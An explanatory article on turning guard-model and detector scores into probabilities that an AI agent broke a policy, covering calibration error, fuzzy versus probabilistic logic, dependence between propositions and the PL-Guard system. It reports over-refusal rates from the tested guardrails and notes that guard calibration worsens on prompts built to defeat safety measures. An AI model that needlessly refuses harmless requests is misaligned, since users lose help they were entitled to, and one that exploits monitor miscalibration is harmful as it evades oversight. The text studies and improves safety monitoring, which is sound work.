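# Combining Calibrated Detector Scores into Probabilities of Rule Violation

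## What detector scores say and what a rule asks

Many AI safety systems automatically check whether a rule has been broken. For example, a company that runs a customer-service agent built on a large language model may want to stop any message that violates its privacy policy before the customer sees it. These systems usually use detectors. A detector is a model or program that reads a case (a message, a prompt, or a step in an agent's run) and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for one yes-or-no fact about it, called a proposition. Many detectors are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Most rules involve more than one proposition, so the system has to combine several scores into one number, which its operators will want to read as the probability that the rule was broken. Whether that reading is correct depends partly on how good the detectors are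 and partly on a quantity that no single detector measures.

### Rules as formulas

To make a rule checkable by machine, someone writes it as a Boolean formula, which joins propositions with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the rule "do not give personal data to someone whose identity has not been checked" is violated when "A and B" is true, where A stands for "the message contains personal data" and B for "the recipient is unverified". Neither alone breaks the rule, since a verified customer may hear her own booking number and an unverified recipient may hear the opening hours.

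Evaluations of real agents already cover both the handling of personal data and identity verification. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has separate customer-service checks for the two. The personal-data check explicitly permits telling customers about their own accounts, and the authentication check flags an agent that opens an account given only a name. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank whose roughly 700 policy and product documents include identity-verification workflows.

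Larger policies nest these formulas. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, had a language model score 16 propositions about a prompt and its response, then passed the scores to ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules over uncertain facts. One rule holds when the prompt asks for wrongdoing and the response gives steps. "Unsafe compliance" holds when at least one of eight such conjunctions holds. An earlier guardrail, *R²-Guard* (2024), similarly fed a probability for each category of harm into logical rules to get one overall probability that a prompt was unsafe. The idea also applies beyond text. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, wrote down the assumptions behind a safety proof for an underwater vehicle, joined them in a formula, and gave each assumption its own monitor.

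### Calibrated scores

Guard models do not natively output probabilities, so the standard workaround is to convert their raw values (logits). *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes taking the logits for two candidate answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaling them into two positive numbers that sum to one. PL-Guard does the same with "True" and "False". This gives the score the format of a probability, but any two positive numbers can be rescaled to sum to one, so the format alone does not make the score calibrated. Chatterji and colleagues concede that their scores "are not calibrated".

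A detector is calibrated if, among the cases it scores p, the proposition is true in a fraction p of them, for every p it outputs. Of 100 messages that a calibrated detector scores 0.7 for "contains personal data", about 70 should contain some. Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which groups labelled cases into bins by score and plots how often the proposition was true in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, so a large deviation from the diagonal may come from a handful of examples. *NEXUS* (2026), which scores the risk of actions by tool-using agents, treats its diagram as a qualitative diagnostic only, because it spreads 128 cases over 15 bins.

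Two numbers summarise the diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average score|

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, and it can differ a lot from the ECE, which is the average gap across cases. If 95% of cases fall in bins with no gap and 5% fall in a bin where the score is off by 0.4, the ECE is 0.02 and the maximum error is 0.4. If that bin holds the cases near the blocking threshold, the low ECE is little evidence that the scores are accurate enough for blocking decisions.

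ECE can also change sharply when scores barely move. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, consider two equally common cases, one where the proposition is always true and one where it is always false. A detector that scores both 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead scores the true case 0.501 and the false case 0.499, its ECE jumps to almost 0.5. Binned ECE shows this jump only if a bin edge separates the two scores.

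Published calibration figures for guard models also tend to measure something slightly weaker than what is needed to apply a rule. They compare the model's confidence in its verdict, whether yes or no, with how often the verdict is right. Suppose a detector gives half of all cases a score of 0.9, of which 80% are true, and the other half a score of 0.1, of which none are. Its confidence is always 0.9 and its verdicts are right 90% of the time, so this version of ECE is zero. But the formula uses the probability that the proposition is true, and both scores are off by 0.1 as estimates of that probability.

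With that caveat, the measured calibration of guard models is poor. Liu and colleagues audited nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found none with an average ECE below 10%. Several of them made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Newer guards look somewhat better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen guards and found average ECEs from about 9%, for their own guard, to 26%. The largest Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its average ECE was 14%, so a guard can rank well without giving accurate probabilities.

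Miscalibration is often easy to reduce. Post-hoc calibration leaves the detector unchanged and uses held-out labelled cases to fit a small correction to its scores. Platt scaling replaces the raw output z with σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a and b are fitted to the labelled cases. Temperature scaling divides z by a single fitted parameter, the temperature T, and a T above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle. Guo and colleagues were surprised at how often this single parameter was enough. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six open-weight general-purpose language models as content moderators, found all six overconfident, and cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by fitting one temperature to each model. In *NEXUS*, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.085 to 0.013.

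Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores and does not move any of them across 0.5, so it improves a detector's calibration but not its ability to separate violations from other cases. It also relies on new cases resembling the held-back ones, which people trying to get past a guard have every reason to prevent. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 34.9% for the guard model WildGuard on prompts written to defeat safety measures, even though it classified those prompts very well. Temperature scaling can also do little for detectors whose scores are nearly all zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict and gave such scores in 99.8% of cases.

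### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose that 40% of a company's messages go to unverified recipients. A detector that outputs 0.4 for every message, without reading any of them, is perfectly calibrated for B, because B is true in 40% of the cases it scores 0.4. Gopalan and Hu use this constant predictor to show that calibration alone does not make a prediction useful.

A milder form of this occurs in practice. Someone choosing a moderator by calibration error alone from the five models in Hu's main ranking would have picked OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of the harmful content, more than any other model.

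Calibration does give a guarantee about groups. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) proves that if an exactly calibrated detector scores the violation itself, and the system lets through every case that scores below some threshold τ, the share of violations among the cases let through is at most τ. The guarantee also holds for the constant detector. If 2% of messages break the rule and the operator tolerates 3%, a detector that always outputs 0.02 lets everything through and meets the target. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, concludes that an error target at or above the base rate "certifies a screener that does no work".

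Calibration also guarantees accuracy only on average within each group. Gopalan and Hu note that two calibrated forecasters can put the chance of rain on the same day at 60% and 30%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

### Two probabilities do not fix the probability of the pair

If the detectors are calibrated and informative, and a message scores 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, how likely is it that the message breaks the rule?

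Be generous and suppose that the scores hold up jointly: among all messages with this particular pair of scores, 70 in 100 contain personal data and 40 in 100 go to unverified recipients. (Separate calibration does not promise this. It fixes how often A is true among messages with an A-score of 0.7, whatever their B-score.) Here is one way the hundred messages could divide:

| | Unverified (B) | Verified (not B) | Total |
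|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data (A) | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| No personal data (not A) | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

And here is another:

| | Unverified (B) | Verified (not B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data (A) | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| No personal data (not A) | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The totals are the same in both tables, so each detector's scores are equally correct in both, but the violation probability is 0.15 in the first and 0.35 in the second. The first table could come from an agent that usually checks who is asking before it shares personal data, so the data goes mainly to verified customers. The second could come from an agent that tends to answer unverified callers, most of whom ask about an account.

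Once the totals are fixed, a two-by-two table has one free number left. If the top-left cell is x, as a fraction of all cases, the others must be 0.7 − x, 0.4 − x and x − 0.1. The two scores don't determine x, because it also depends on the dependence between A and B, meaning how personal data and missing verification go together among these messages. A detector for A alone can't measure that. Better calibration wouldn't help, since the example already assumes both detectors are perfectly calibrated. Fuzzy logic sets x by convention, multiplication sets it by assuming independence, and Fréchet intervals give the range of possible values.

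A system's decision can depend on the missing joint probability. In one trace that Chatterji and colleagues print, a user had asked how to blow up a balloon. The language model gave 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign", and ProbLog computed 0.539 for the conjunction, an unjustified refusal. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system recommended answering the question. But a joint probability of 0.49 is also consistent with the two scores (the other three cells would be 0.377, 0.131 and 0.002, all valid probabilities), and at 0.49 the over-refusal rule would not have fired. The recommendation was right for a question about a balloon, but the two scores alone did not determine it.

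### Different propositions, or the same one twice

Most of the large literature on combining probabilities addresses a different problem. Ruchkin and colleagues distinguish forecast aggregation and ensemble learning, which merge several estimates of the same event, from their own approach, in which monitors estimate different assumptions and a logical formula joins them.

The right way to combine scores of 0.7 and 0.4 depends on what the detectors scored. If the scores are for conditions A and B, and the rule requires both, the probability of a violation cannot exceed 0.4, because every message that satisfies both conditions satisfies B. Averaging the scores to 0.55 therefore gives an impossible answer. If instead two guard models have both scored the proposition "this message breaks the rule", 0.55 is a sensible compromise, though the right answer may be higher than both scores. When violations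 are rare, even a score of 0.4 is evidence of one, because it is above the base rate. With a base rate of one in ten, and two calibrated guards whose scores are independent given whether the message is a violation, Bayes' rule gives about 0.93.

A rule and a stack of classifiers are easy to confuse because both use "or". In PL-Guard's policy, "or" joins eight different ways for a response to be unsafe. A stack applies several safety classifiers to the same case and lets any one of them block it, so its "or" joins verdicts on what may be a single question. Adding a clause to the policy changes what counts as a violation, whereas adding a classifier to the stack changes only the chance of catching one. Dependence matters in both settings, but in a rule it is between facts about the case, and in a stack it is mainly between the classifiers' mistakes.

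### When a combined number is trustworthy

We can judge a combined violation probability by the standard already used for a single detector. It is trustworthy if, among the cases assigned probability p, a fraction p are violations. Some methods return an interval instead, which is trustworthy if it contains the true probability, meaning the frequency of violations among all cases with the same detector scores. For the message above, "0.28" fails this test in both of the worlds in the tables, while "between 0.1 and 0.4" passes in both.

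A trustworthy interval isn't necessarily useful. The interval from 0 to 1 is always trustworthy, for the same reason that the constant base-rate score is always calibrated, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to send a message.

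## Fuzzy truth values

One way to get a number for "A and B" is to choose a function of two inputs in advance and apply it to 0.7 and 0.4. Fuzzy logic provides several such functions, and people who combine neural networks with rules often use them. Fuzzy logic grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets, in which an object can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1, but these degrees are not probabilities.

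### Degree of truth and probability of truth

"This comment is toxic to degree 0.7" describes a borderline case. We may have read the comment carefully and know who wrote it and to whom, but still hesitate to call it toxic because the word has no sharp boundary. "This comment is 70 per cent likely to be toxic" describes uncertainty about a definite case. For example, the comment might contain a word that is a slur in one dialect and a greeting in another, and we don't know which dialect the writer speaks. Learning the dialect would move the probability to 0 or 1. The borderline comment's degree would stay at 0.7 because we already know the relevant facts.

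Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, make the same distinction between fuzzy logic, which deals with vague propositions that can be more or less true, and probability, which measures belief in propositions that are either true or false. They reject the idea that fuzzy logic is a "poor man's probability theory". We can't test a degree of truth of 0.7 for calibration as we can a probability, because a borderline comment never turns out to be toxic or not.

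Detector scores are usually meant as probabilities. Developers typically train detectors on yes-or-no labels, so even for a vague word, the score estimates how likely a labeller is to answer "yes". But neurosymbolic AI, the field that joins neural networks to logical rules, often treats such scores as degrees of truth. *ULLER* (van Krieken, Badreddine and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common language for these systems, and its fuzzy version uses a classifier's probability of "yes" directly as a truth value. The practice is common. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) sorts 26 systems by type of logic, of which ten are fuzzy and thirteen Boolean. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) calls the field's use of fuzzy logic "often relatively naive", because systems tend to use it, wrongly, as a smooth substitute for Boolean logic.

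### Three versions of "and", "or" and "not"

Mainstream fuzzy logic is truth-functional: the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. The function that computes "and" is a t-norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the conditions that a t-norm has to meet. The order and grouping of the inputs make no difference, raising an input never lowers the output, and combining any value with 1 leaves it unchanged. These conditions force the ordinary truth table when all inputs are 0 or 1, but they leave a lot of freedom in between. Three t-norms matter most, because every other continuous t-norm can be pieced together from them. Each comes with a matching "or":

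| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b) | a × b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| a or b | max(a, b) | a + b − a × b | min(1, a + b) |
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| "A and B" for scores 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| "A or B" for scores 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 1 |

*From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, lists these formulas. Strictly speaking, Gödel and product logic use a different "not", which is 1 when the input is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise. With that version, a score of 0.01 for "the recipient is unverified" would make "the recipient is verified" completely false. Engineers generally use 1 − a instead, which is also the correct rule for probabilities.

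The Gödel and Łukasiewicz values for "A and B", 0.4 and 0.1, are the highest and lowest possible probabilities. The lowest is 0.1 because 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 1.1, so A and B must overlap by at least 0.1. The probability of "A or B" is 1.1 minus the overlap, so it is lowest when the overlap is largest. The Gödel "or", 0.7, is therefore the lowest possible probability, and the Łukasiewicz "or", 1, is the highest.

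An operator could deliberately use the Gödel "and" as a valid worst case for a rule that is violated only when two conditions both hold. But most policies mix "and" with "or", and the result is then no longer guaranteed to be a worst case. Take a policy with two ways to break it, "(A and B) or (C and D)", where all four propositions have probability 0.7. The probability of a violation can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The Gödel value is 0.7, because it takes the highest possible figure for each "and" and then the lowest possible figure for the "or". The Łukasiewicz value is 0.8, because it does the reverse. Neither value is a bound on the probability of a violation, and Gödel logic, which was the cautious choice for a single "and", now gives the smaller number. PL-Guard's rule for unsafe compliance has this mixed shape, with eight conjunctions joined by "or".

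### A formula that has to equal 0.7

In that example the true probability depends on facts that the scores leave open, so one might forgive any single number for missing it. Here is a formula where nothing is open:

(A and B) or (A and not B)

Someone could easily write this formula by splitting a rule about personal data into one clause for unverified recipients and one for verified recipients. Every message with personal data falls under exactly one of the clauses, so the formula is true exactly when A is true, and its probability is 0.7. The dependence between A and B doesn't change this. In the two tables for the hundred messages, the sums are 15 + 55 and 35 + 35, which both equal 70.

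The three logics compute it like this:

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| A and not B | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| Whole formula | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.4 |

All three values are too low. The Gödel "or" keeps only the larger clause's value, but the clauses never hold together, so their probabilities should be added. The product "or" adds them but then subtracts about 0.12 for an overlap that cannot happen. The independence assumption does not cause this error, because a method that assumes independence and tracks which combinations exclude each other would get 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.7. The Łukasiewicz "or" correctly adds the two clauses' values, but each value is the lowest possible for its clause, and they cannot both be right because the true probabilities must sum to 0.7.

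The practical problem is that the score now depends on the rule's wording. Under any of the three logics, a system with a blocking threshold of 0.65 would block the message if the rule were written as "contains personal data" but send it if the rule listed the two cases.

The problem, Hájek and his co-authors explain, is that Łukasiewicz logic has a stricter notion of equivalence than classical logic. Two formulas are classically equivalent if they agree whenever each proposition is true or false, and a probability must give them the same value. Equivalence in Łukasiewicz logic also requires them to agree at all intermediate values, so it implies classical equivalence, but the reverse does not hold. Hájek and colleagues trace some well-known misunderstandings about fuzzy logic to neglect of this difference. Simplifying every rule before evaluating it would solve the problem for this particular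 formula, but not for "A and B", which cannot be simplified further.

### Why no other function would do better

Replacing these three t-norms with a cleverer one, or with a function fitted to data, would still not get the probabilities right, as the example of a single coin shows.

Let A be "the coin landed heads", with probability 0.5. "Not A" also has probability 0.5. The probability of "A and A" is 0.5, and the probability of "A and not A" is 0. A function that computes "and" from only the values of the two parts gets 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so it must return the same answer for both and get at least one wrong, however much data we have about the coin. The Gödel "and" returns 0.5, which is right only for "A and A". The Łukasiewicz "and" returns 0, which is right only for "A and not A". The product returns 0.25, which is wrong for both.

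A program can detect that A appears twice and treat that as a special case, but different propositions can be just as closely related without the formula showing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, the probability that the sun shines at noon tomorrow and it rains at midnight isn't determined by the two separate probabilities, because the events are not generally independent. Likewise, to match both tables for the customer-service agent, a function would have to turn 0.7 and 0.4 into both 0.15 and 0.35.

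None of this is an objection if the values are degrees of truth. If a comment is toxic to degree 0.5, it is not obviously a mistake to call it "toxic and not toxic" to degree 0.5, since people often say such things about borderline cases. Someone may also not want to insist that the comment is either toxic or not toxic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no t-norm makes "A or not A" fully true in every case when "or" is read as the maximum, and adding this law as an axiom gives back classical two-valued logic. For the coin, however, "heads or not heads" is certain, so a calculus that gives it less than 1 (the Gödel version gives 0.5) does not describe the coin correctly.

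### When a fuzzy value is a correct probability

Each logic gives correct probabilities for some kinds of dependence. The Gödel functions are correct when the events are nested, meaning that one happens only if the other does. Van Krieken and Badreddine's paper gives an example with dice. The probability that a roll is both a six and even is 1/6, because every six is even, and the minimum of 1/6 and 1/2 is also 1/6. Multiplying gives 1/12, which, as van Krieken and colleagues point out, is the probability of rolling a six on one die and an even number on another.

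Some propositions in content policies are nested. Every message that contains a passport number contains personal data, and every comment that is severely toxic is at least mildly toxic. If all the propositions in a rule form a chain, each inside the next, then minimum and maximum are correct for any formula made of "and" and "or". This is because the overlap of two events in the chain is the smaller event and their union is the larger one, so each step returns an event already in the chain.

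The chain also offers a way to interpret Gödel's numbers as proportions of labellers. Suppose that labellers differ only in how strict they are, so that anyone who calls a comment threatening also calls it rude. If 70% say "rude" and 40% say "threatening", then exactly 40% say both. In practice, one labeller may be strict about rudeness and lenient about threats, and another the reverse, and then fewer than 40% say both.

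The pattern does not hold when "not" applies to only part of a formula. Suppose A holds in 70% of cases, B holds in 40%, and every case that satisfies B also satisfies A. Then "A and not B" has probability 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, but its Gödel value is min(0.7, 1 − 0.4) = 0.6. Negating the whole formula at the end is safe, since a statement with probability p is always false with probability 1 − p.

The Łukasiewicz "and" gives the correct probability when two events overlap as little as their probabilities permit. The clearest cases are mutually exclusive events. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, uses the example of a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. If we are sure that exactly one light is on but have no idea which, each has probability 0.5 and "red and green" has probability 0. The Łukasiewicz "and" gives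 0, the product gives 0.25 and the Gödel "and" gives 0.5. The Łukasiewicz "or" is correct under the same condition, and here it gives "red or green" a probability of 1.

In the running example, the smallest possible overlap, 0.1, would be strange because every message to a verified customer would have to contain personal data. The cell for "no personal data, verified recipient" would be empty, whereas the two example tables have 5 and 25 messages there. With more than two propositions, it also isn't always possible for every pair to have the smallest overlap, though every pair can always be nested. For example, three propositions with probability 0.5 can be nested if they are the same event, but they cannot all exclude each other, because their probabilities add up to 1.5. A formula that applies the Łukasiewicz "and" to each pair would give all three pairs a probability of 0, and these values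 cannot all be correct.

So choosing between the logics amounts to making a claim about dependence, and an operator needs information beyond the two scores to make that claim well.

### What fuzzy logic is good for

Fuzzy logic was made to represent and combine degrees, and it does this well. That is useful for content policies, which are full of words like "harassing", "graphic" and "detailed", when someone wants to measure how far a message goes rather than how likely it is to break a rule. De Smet and De Raedt give the example of a rule that happiness requires coffee or a publication. With half a coffee and half a publication, the Łukasiewicz "or" is 1, so the requirement is fully met. This is a defensible convention for amounts, but it would be a mistake for two 50% chances unless exactly one of the two events must happen.

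It is also possible to use fuzzy logic and probability together without confusing them. Hájek and colleagues do it by introducing a new fuzzy proposition, "A is probable", whose degree of truth is the probability of A. "Probable" is a vague word, so a degree is appropriate. Their notation then separates two statements that are easy to run together:

- "A is probable, and B is probable", which fuzzy logic can evaluate from 0.7 and 0.4, giving 0.4 with the Gödel "and".
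- "'A and B' is probable", whose degree is the probability of the conjunction, 0.15 or 0.35 in the two tables.

A system that takes the minimum of its detector scores computes the degree to which "A is probable and B is probable" is true, and usually reports it as the probability of "A and B". Hájek and his co-authors apply fuzzy logic to probabilities correctly by adding axioms that force the degrees of all "is probable" statements to behave as a probability, and they prove that the resulting theory is complete. Given only that A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.4, the tightest bounds provable in the theory for the probability of "A and B" are 0.1 and 0.4.

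The usual engineering argument for fuzzy values is that they take less computation than exact probabilities. An exact probability is a sum over possible worlds, one for each combination of true and false propositions, and the number of worlds doubles with every proposition added. A formula can be compiled into a more compact form, but Marra and colleagues note that this form can still be exponentially large, while computing a fuzzy value takes a single pass through the formula as written. Fuzzy functions are also differentiable almost everywhere, so a developer can train a neural network directly against a rule by adjusting its outputs towards values that satisfy the rule. This is a real advantage when training with thousands of interlocking constraints, but it matters much less when checking a typical safety policy. PL-Guard's 16 propositions, for example, give 65,536 worlds, which a computer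 can go through quickly.

The choice of logic also makes little difference when every score is close to 0 or 1. With scores of 0.99 and 0.98, the three values for "and" all lie between 0.97 and 0.98, and if every score is exactly 0 or 1, they agree with ordinary Boolean logic. When scores are low, however, the relative differences can be large. Two scores of 0.02 give 0.02, 0.0004 and 0, which would mean 20,000, 400 and 0 expected violations in a million such messages.

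A system may not need a probability, though. If a team of reviewers has time to read the hundred most suspicious messages each day, it only needs the messages in the right order. The Gödel functions suit this use because they only compare scores. Rescaling all the detectors with the same temperature would change the combined values but not the ranking of the messages. (A separate temperature for each detector can change the ranking, because it can change which score is smaller.) However, the Gödel "and" loses information by keeping only the smaller score. It gives 0.4 to a message with scores (0.4, 0.4) and to one with scores (0.4, 0.99), although the second has at least a 39% chance of breaking the rule and the first may have none. The Łukasiewicz "and" separates these two messages but gives 0 to every pair of scores that adds up to 1 or less, so (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1) get the same value.

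There is some experimental evidence on ranking. Derkinderen and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a four-by-four Sudoku made of images of digits was valid, and built the rules of Sudoku into the network using different logics. They measured average precision, which depends only on how well the system ranks valid grids above invalid ones:

| Logic | Average precision (median of ten runs) | Training time |
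|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 99.7% | 54 seconds |
| Product | 99.7% | 115 seconds |
| Gödel | 99.2% | 44 seconds |
| Łukasiewicz | 50.0% | 9 seconds |
| No rules | 52.7% | 2 seconds |

Two of the three fuzzy logics ranked about as well as proper probabilities, but the product version took twice as long to train, which somewhat weakens the argument for using fuzzy logic to save computation. The Łukasiewicz version learned nothing, probably because its "and" reaches zero too easily when there are many conditions. For example, twenty conditions that each hold to degree 0.95 combine to 0. Where the function is flat, training has no gradient to follow.

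Good ranking on one task didn't carry over to another. When the same researchers trained networks to add two handwritten numbers, the probabilistic version got 98% right for one-digit numbers and 92% for four-digit numbers, while the Gödel version fell from 64% to 0.3%. Many pairs of numbers have the same sum, so the probability of a sum is the total over all those pairs, but the Gödel "or" counts only the highest-scoring one. This is the same error that turned 0.7 into 0.6 in the split rule, and it may explain part of the drop. Training could explain the rest, because these networks learned through the logic. A safety system would normally apply the logic to detectors that already exist.

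## Multiplying probabilities

Van Krieken and colleagues note that most neurosymbolic systems that treat detector scores as probabilities multiply them. Scores of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B give 0.28, which is correct if A and B are independent. If they aren't, a short formula gives the exact size and direction of the error.

### The covariance formula

Let A equal 1 when the message contains personal data and 0 when it doesn't, and define B in the same way for an unverified recipient. The product A × B equals 1 only when both facts hold, so its average over many messages is P(A and B). The covariance of A and B is, by definition, this average minus the product of the two separate averages. Rearranging gives:

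P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

Multiplication leaves out the last term. The same term appears with a minus sign in the formula for "or", because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). For the two example tables of a hundred messages, the numbers are:

| | Independent | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| A and B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| A or B | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

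With positive dependence, as in the second table, multiplying probabilities underestimates the probability of breaking a rule that is broken only when all its conditions hold, so the system misses violations. It overestimates the probability that at least one rule is broken, so the system raises false alarms. Negative dependence reverses both errors. Negating one proposition also reverses the sign of the covariance. For example, if personal data and unverified recipients have a covariance of +0.07, personal data and verified recipients have a covariance of −0.07.

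For a longer list of conditions, the product is too low if each condition becomes more likely once the earlier ones hold. Checking the conditions in pairs is not enough to rule out an error. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the three conditions could be that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that exactly one lands heads. Any two of these are independent, and each has probability 0.5. The product for all three is therefore 0.125, but the true probability is 0 because they can never all hold at once.

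The covariance is small when the scores are near 0 or 1; for two scores of 0.99, it is below 0.01. But a small absolute error can be a large relative one when the conditions are rare. Two scores of 0.02 multiply to 1 in 2,500. If the second condition holds in half of the cases where the first does, the true probability of both is 1 in 100, 25 times higher.

### Which covariance matters

The formula has to hold among messages with the same pair of scores, so the relevant covariance is the one within that group. This covariance can be zero even if the two facts are strongly correlated across all messages.

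Suppose that half of a company's messages answer account calls and half answer general enquiries. In account calls, 80% of messages contain personal data and 80% go to unverified recipients. In general enquiries, both figures are 10%. The two properties are independent within each kind of message. Across all messages, each property holds 45% of the time and both hold 32.5% of the time. Detectors that distinguish the two kinds of message will both output 0.8 for account calls and 0.1 for general enquiries, and the products, 0.64 and 0.01, are correct. Detectors that can't distinguish them will both output 0.45 for every message, and multiplying will give about 0.2 instead of the correct 0.325.

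So a correlation in the logs does not mean that multiplying the probabilities is wrong for individual messages. The dependence that makes multiplication inaccurate comes from factors that influence both facts but are not reflected in the scores, and a more informative detector can reduce it.

### Possible worlds

ProbLog, the language that PL-Guard uses, extends multiplication to whole formulas. A ProbLog program consists of base facts, each with a probability, and logical rules. In KU Leuven's official tutorial *Tossing coins*, the base facts are that one coin lands heads, with probability 0.5, and that another does, with probability 0.6. A rule defines "two heads", and ProbLog computes its probability as 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

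For a more complicated formula, ProbLog adds up possible worlds, the combinations of true and false base facts. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, who used ProbLog to steer learning agents away from unsafe actions, set out the calculation. The probability of a world is the product of p for every true fact and 1 − p for every false one, and the probability of a formula is the sum over the worlds in which it holds. For the split rule "(A and B) or (A and not B)", the worlds are:

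| World | Probability | Does the formula hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | yes |
| A and not B | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | yes |
| B and not A | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | no |
| neither | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | no |

The sum is 0.70, which is correct. The product t-norm gave 0.58 because fuzzy logic evaluates formulas recursively, as defined in *Fuzzy Propositional Formulas under the Stable Model Semantics* (2025). It reduces each clause to a number before combining them, which loses the information that both clauses mention A.

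Real policies often repeat propositions. In PL-Guard's policy, four of the eight rules for unsafe compliance require that the response gives steps. They differ in the request, which can be about general wrongdoing, weapons, hacking or abuse. If all five propositions have a score of 0.5, each rule has a probability of 0.25, and the product t-norm gives a probability of 0.68 that at least one of the four holds. That is impossible, because all four require the response to give steps, which has a probability of 0.5. Summing over worlds gives 0.47.

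Adding the four probabilities would give 1, because a world that satisfies several rules would count several times. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) calls this the disjoint-sum problem and notes that it is #P-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but this hardly matters for policies with a dozen or two propositions.

ProbLog therefore removes the errors that come from repetition, but it still assumes that the base facts are independent. A programmer can get around this by adding base facts. To reproduce the second table, for example, one would write three:

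- A, with probability 0.7
- "B holds if A does", with probability 0.5
- "B holds if A doesn't", with probability 1/6

B then still has probability 0.4, and "A and B" has probability 0.35. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, list the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent among the field's misconceptions, and call independence "a modelling choice". But the scores 0.7 and 0.4 don't determine the 0.5 and the 1/6, which have to be supplied separately. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes a separate classifier for each concept as common practice, and such classifiers don't provide these numbers.

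### PL-Guard

PL-Guard applies this method to a chatbot. A language model, Phi-3-medium, drafts a response to the user. PL-Guard then prompts the same model with the request, the draft and a description of one proposition, such as "the response refuses", to answer "True" or "False". It rescales the probabilities of these two words to sum to one, repeats this for every proposition and gives the results to ProbLog as independent base facts.

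ProbLog computes a probability for each rule. If the probability of any rule for unsafe compliance exceeds 0.5, PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise, if the probability of a rule for over-refusal exceeds 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. If neither condition is met, it recommends keeping the draft. Phi-3 then writes the final response with the recommendation and the rule probabilities in its prompt.

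Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous. They compared it with the unguarded model, with a model that had the policy in its prompt, and with a judge model that read the draft and gave a verdict. A different language model, Qwen3.5, labelled the final responses:

| | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
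|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Judge model | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through one harmful response out of 200, compared with 44 for the unguarded model and 12 for the judge. But it refused or unnecessarily limited 36 of the 250 harmless requests, compared with 13 for the judge. Which of the two is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. The judge might have given similar results with a stricter threshold, but the experiment did not include one.

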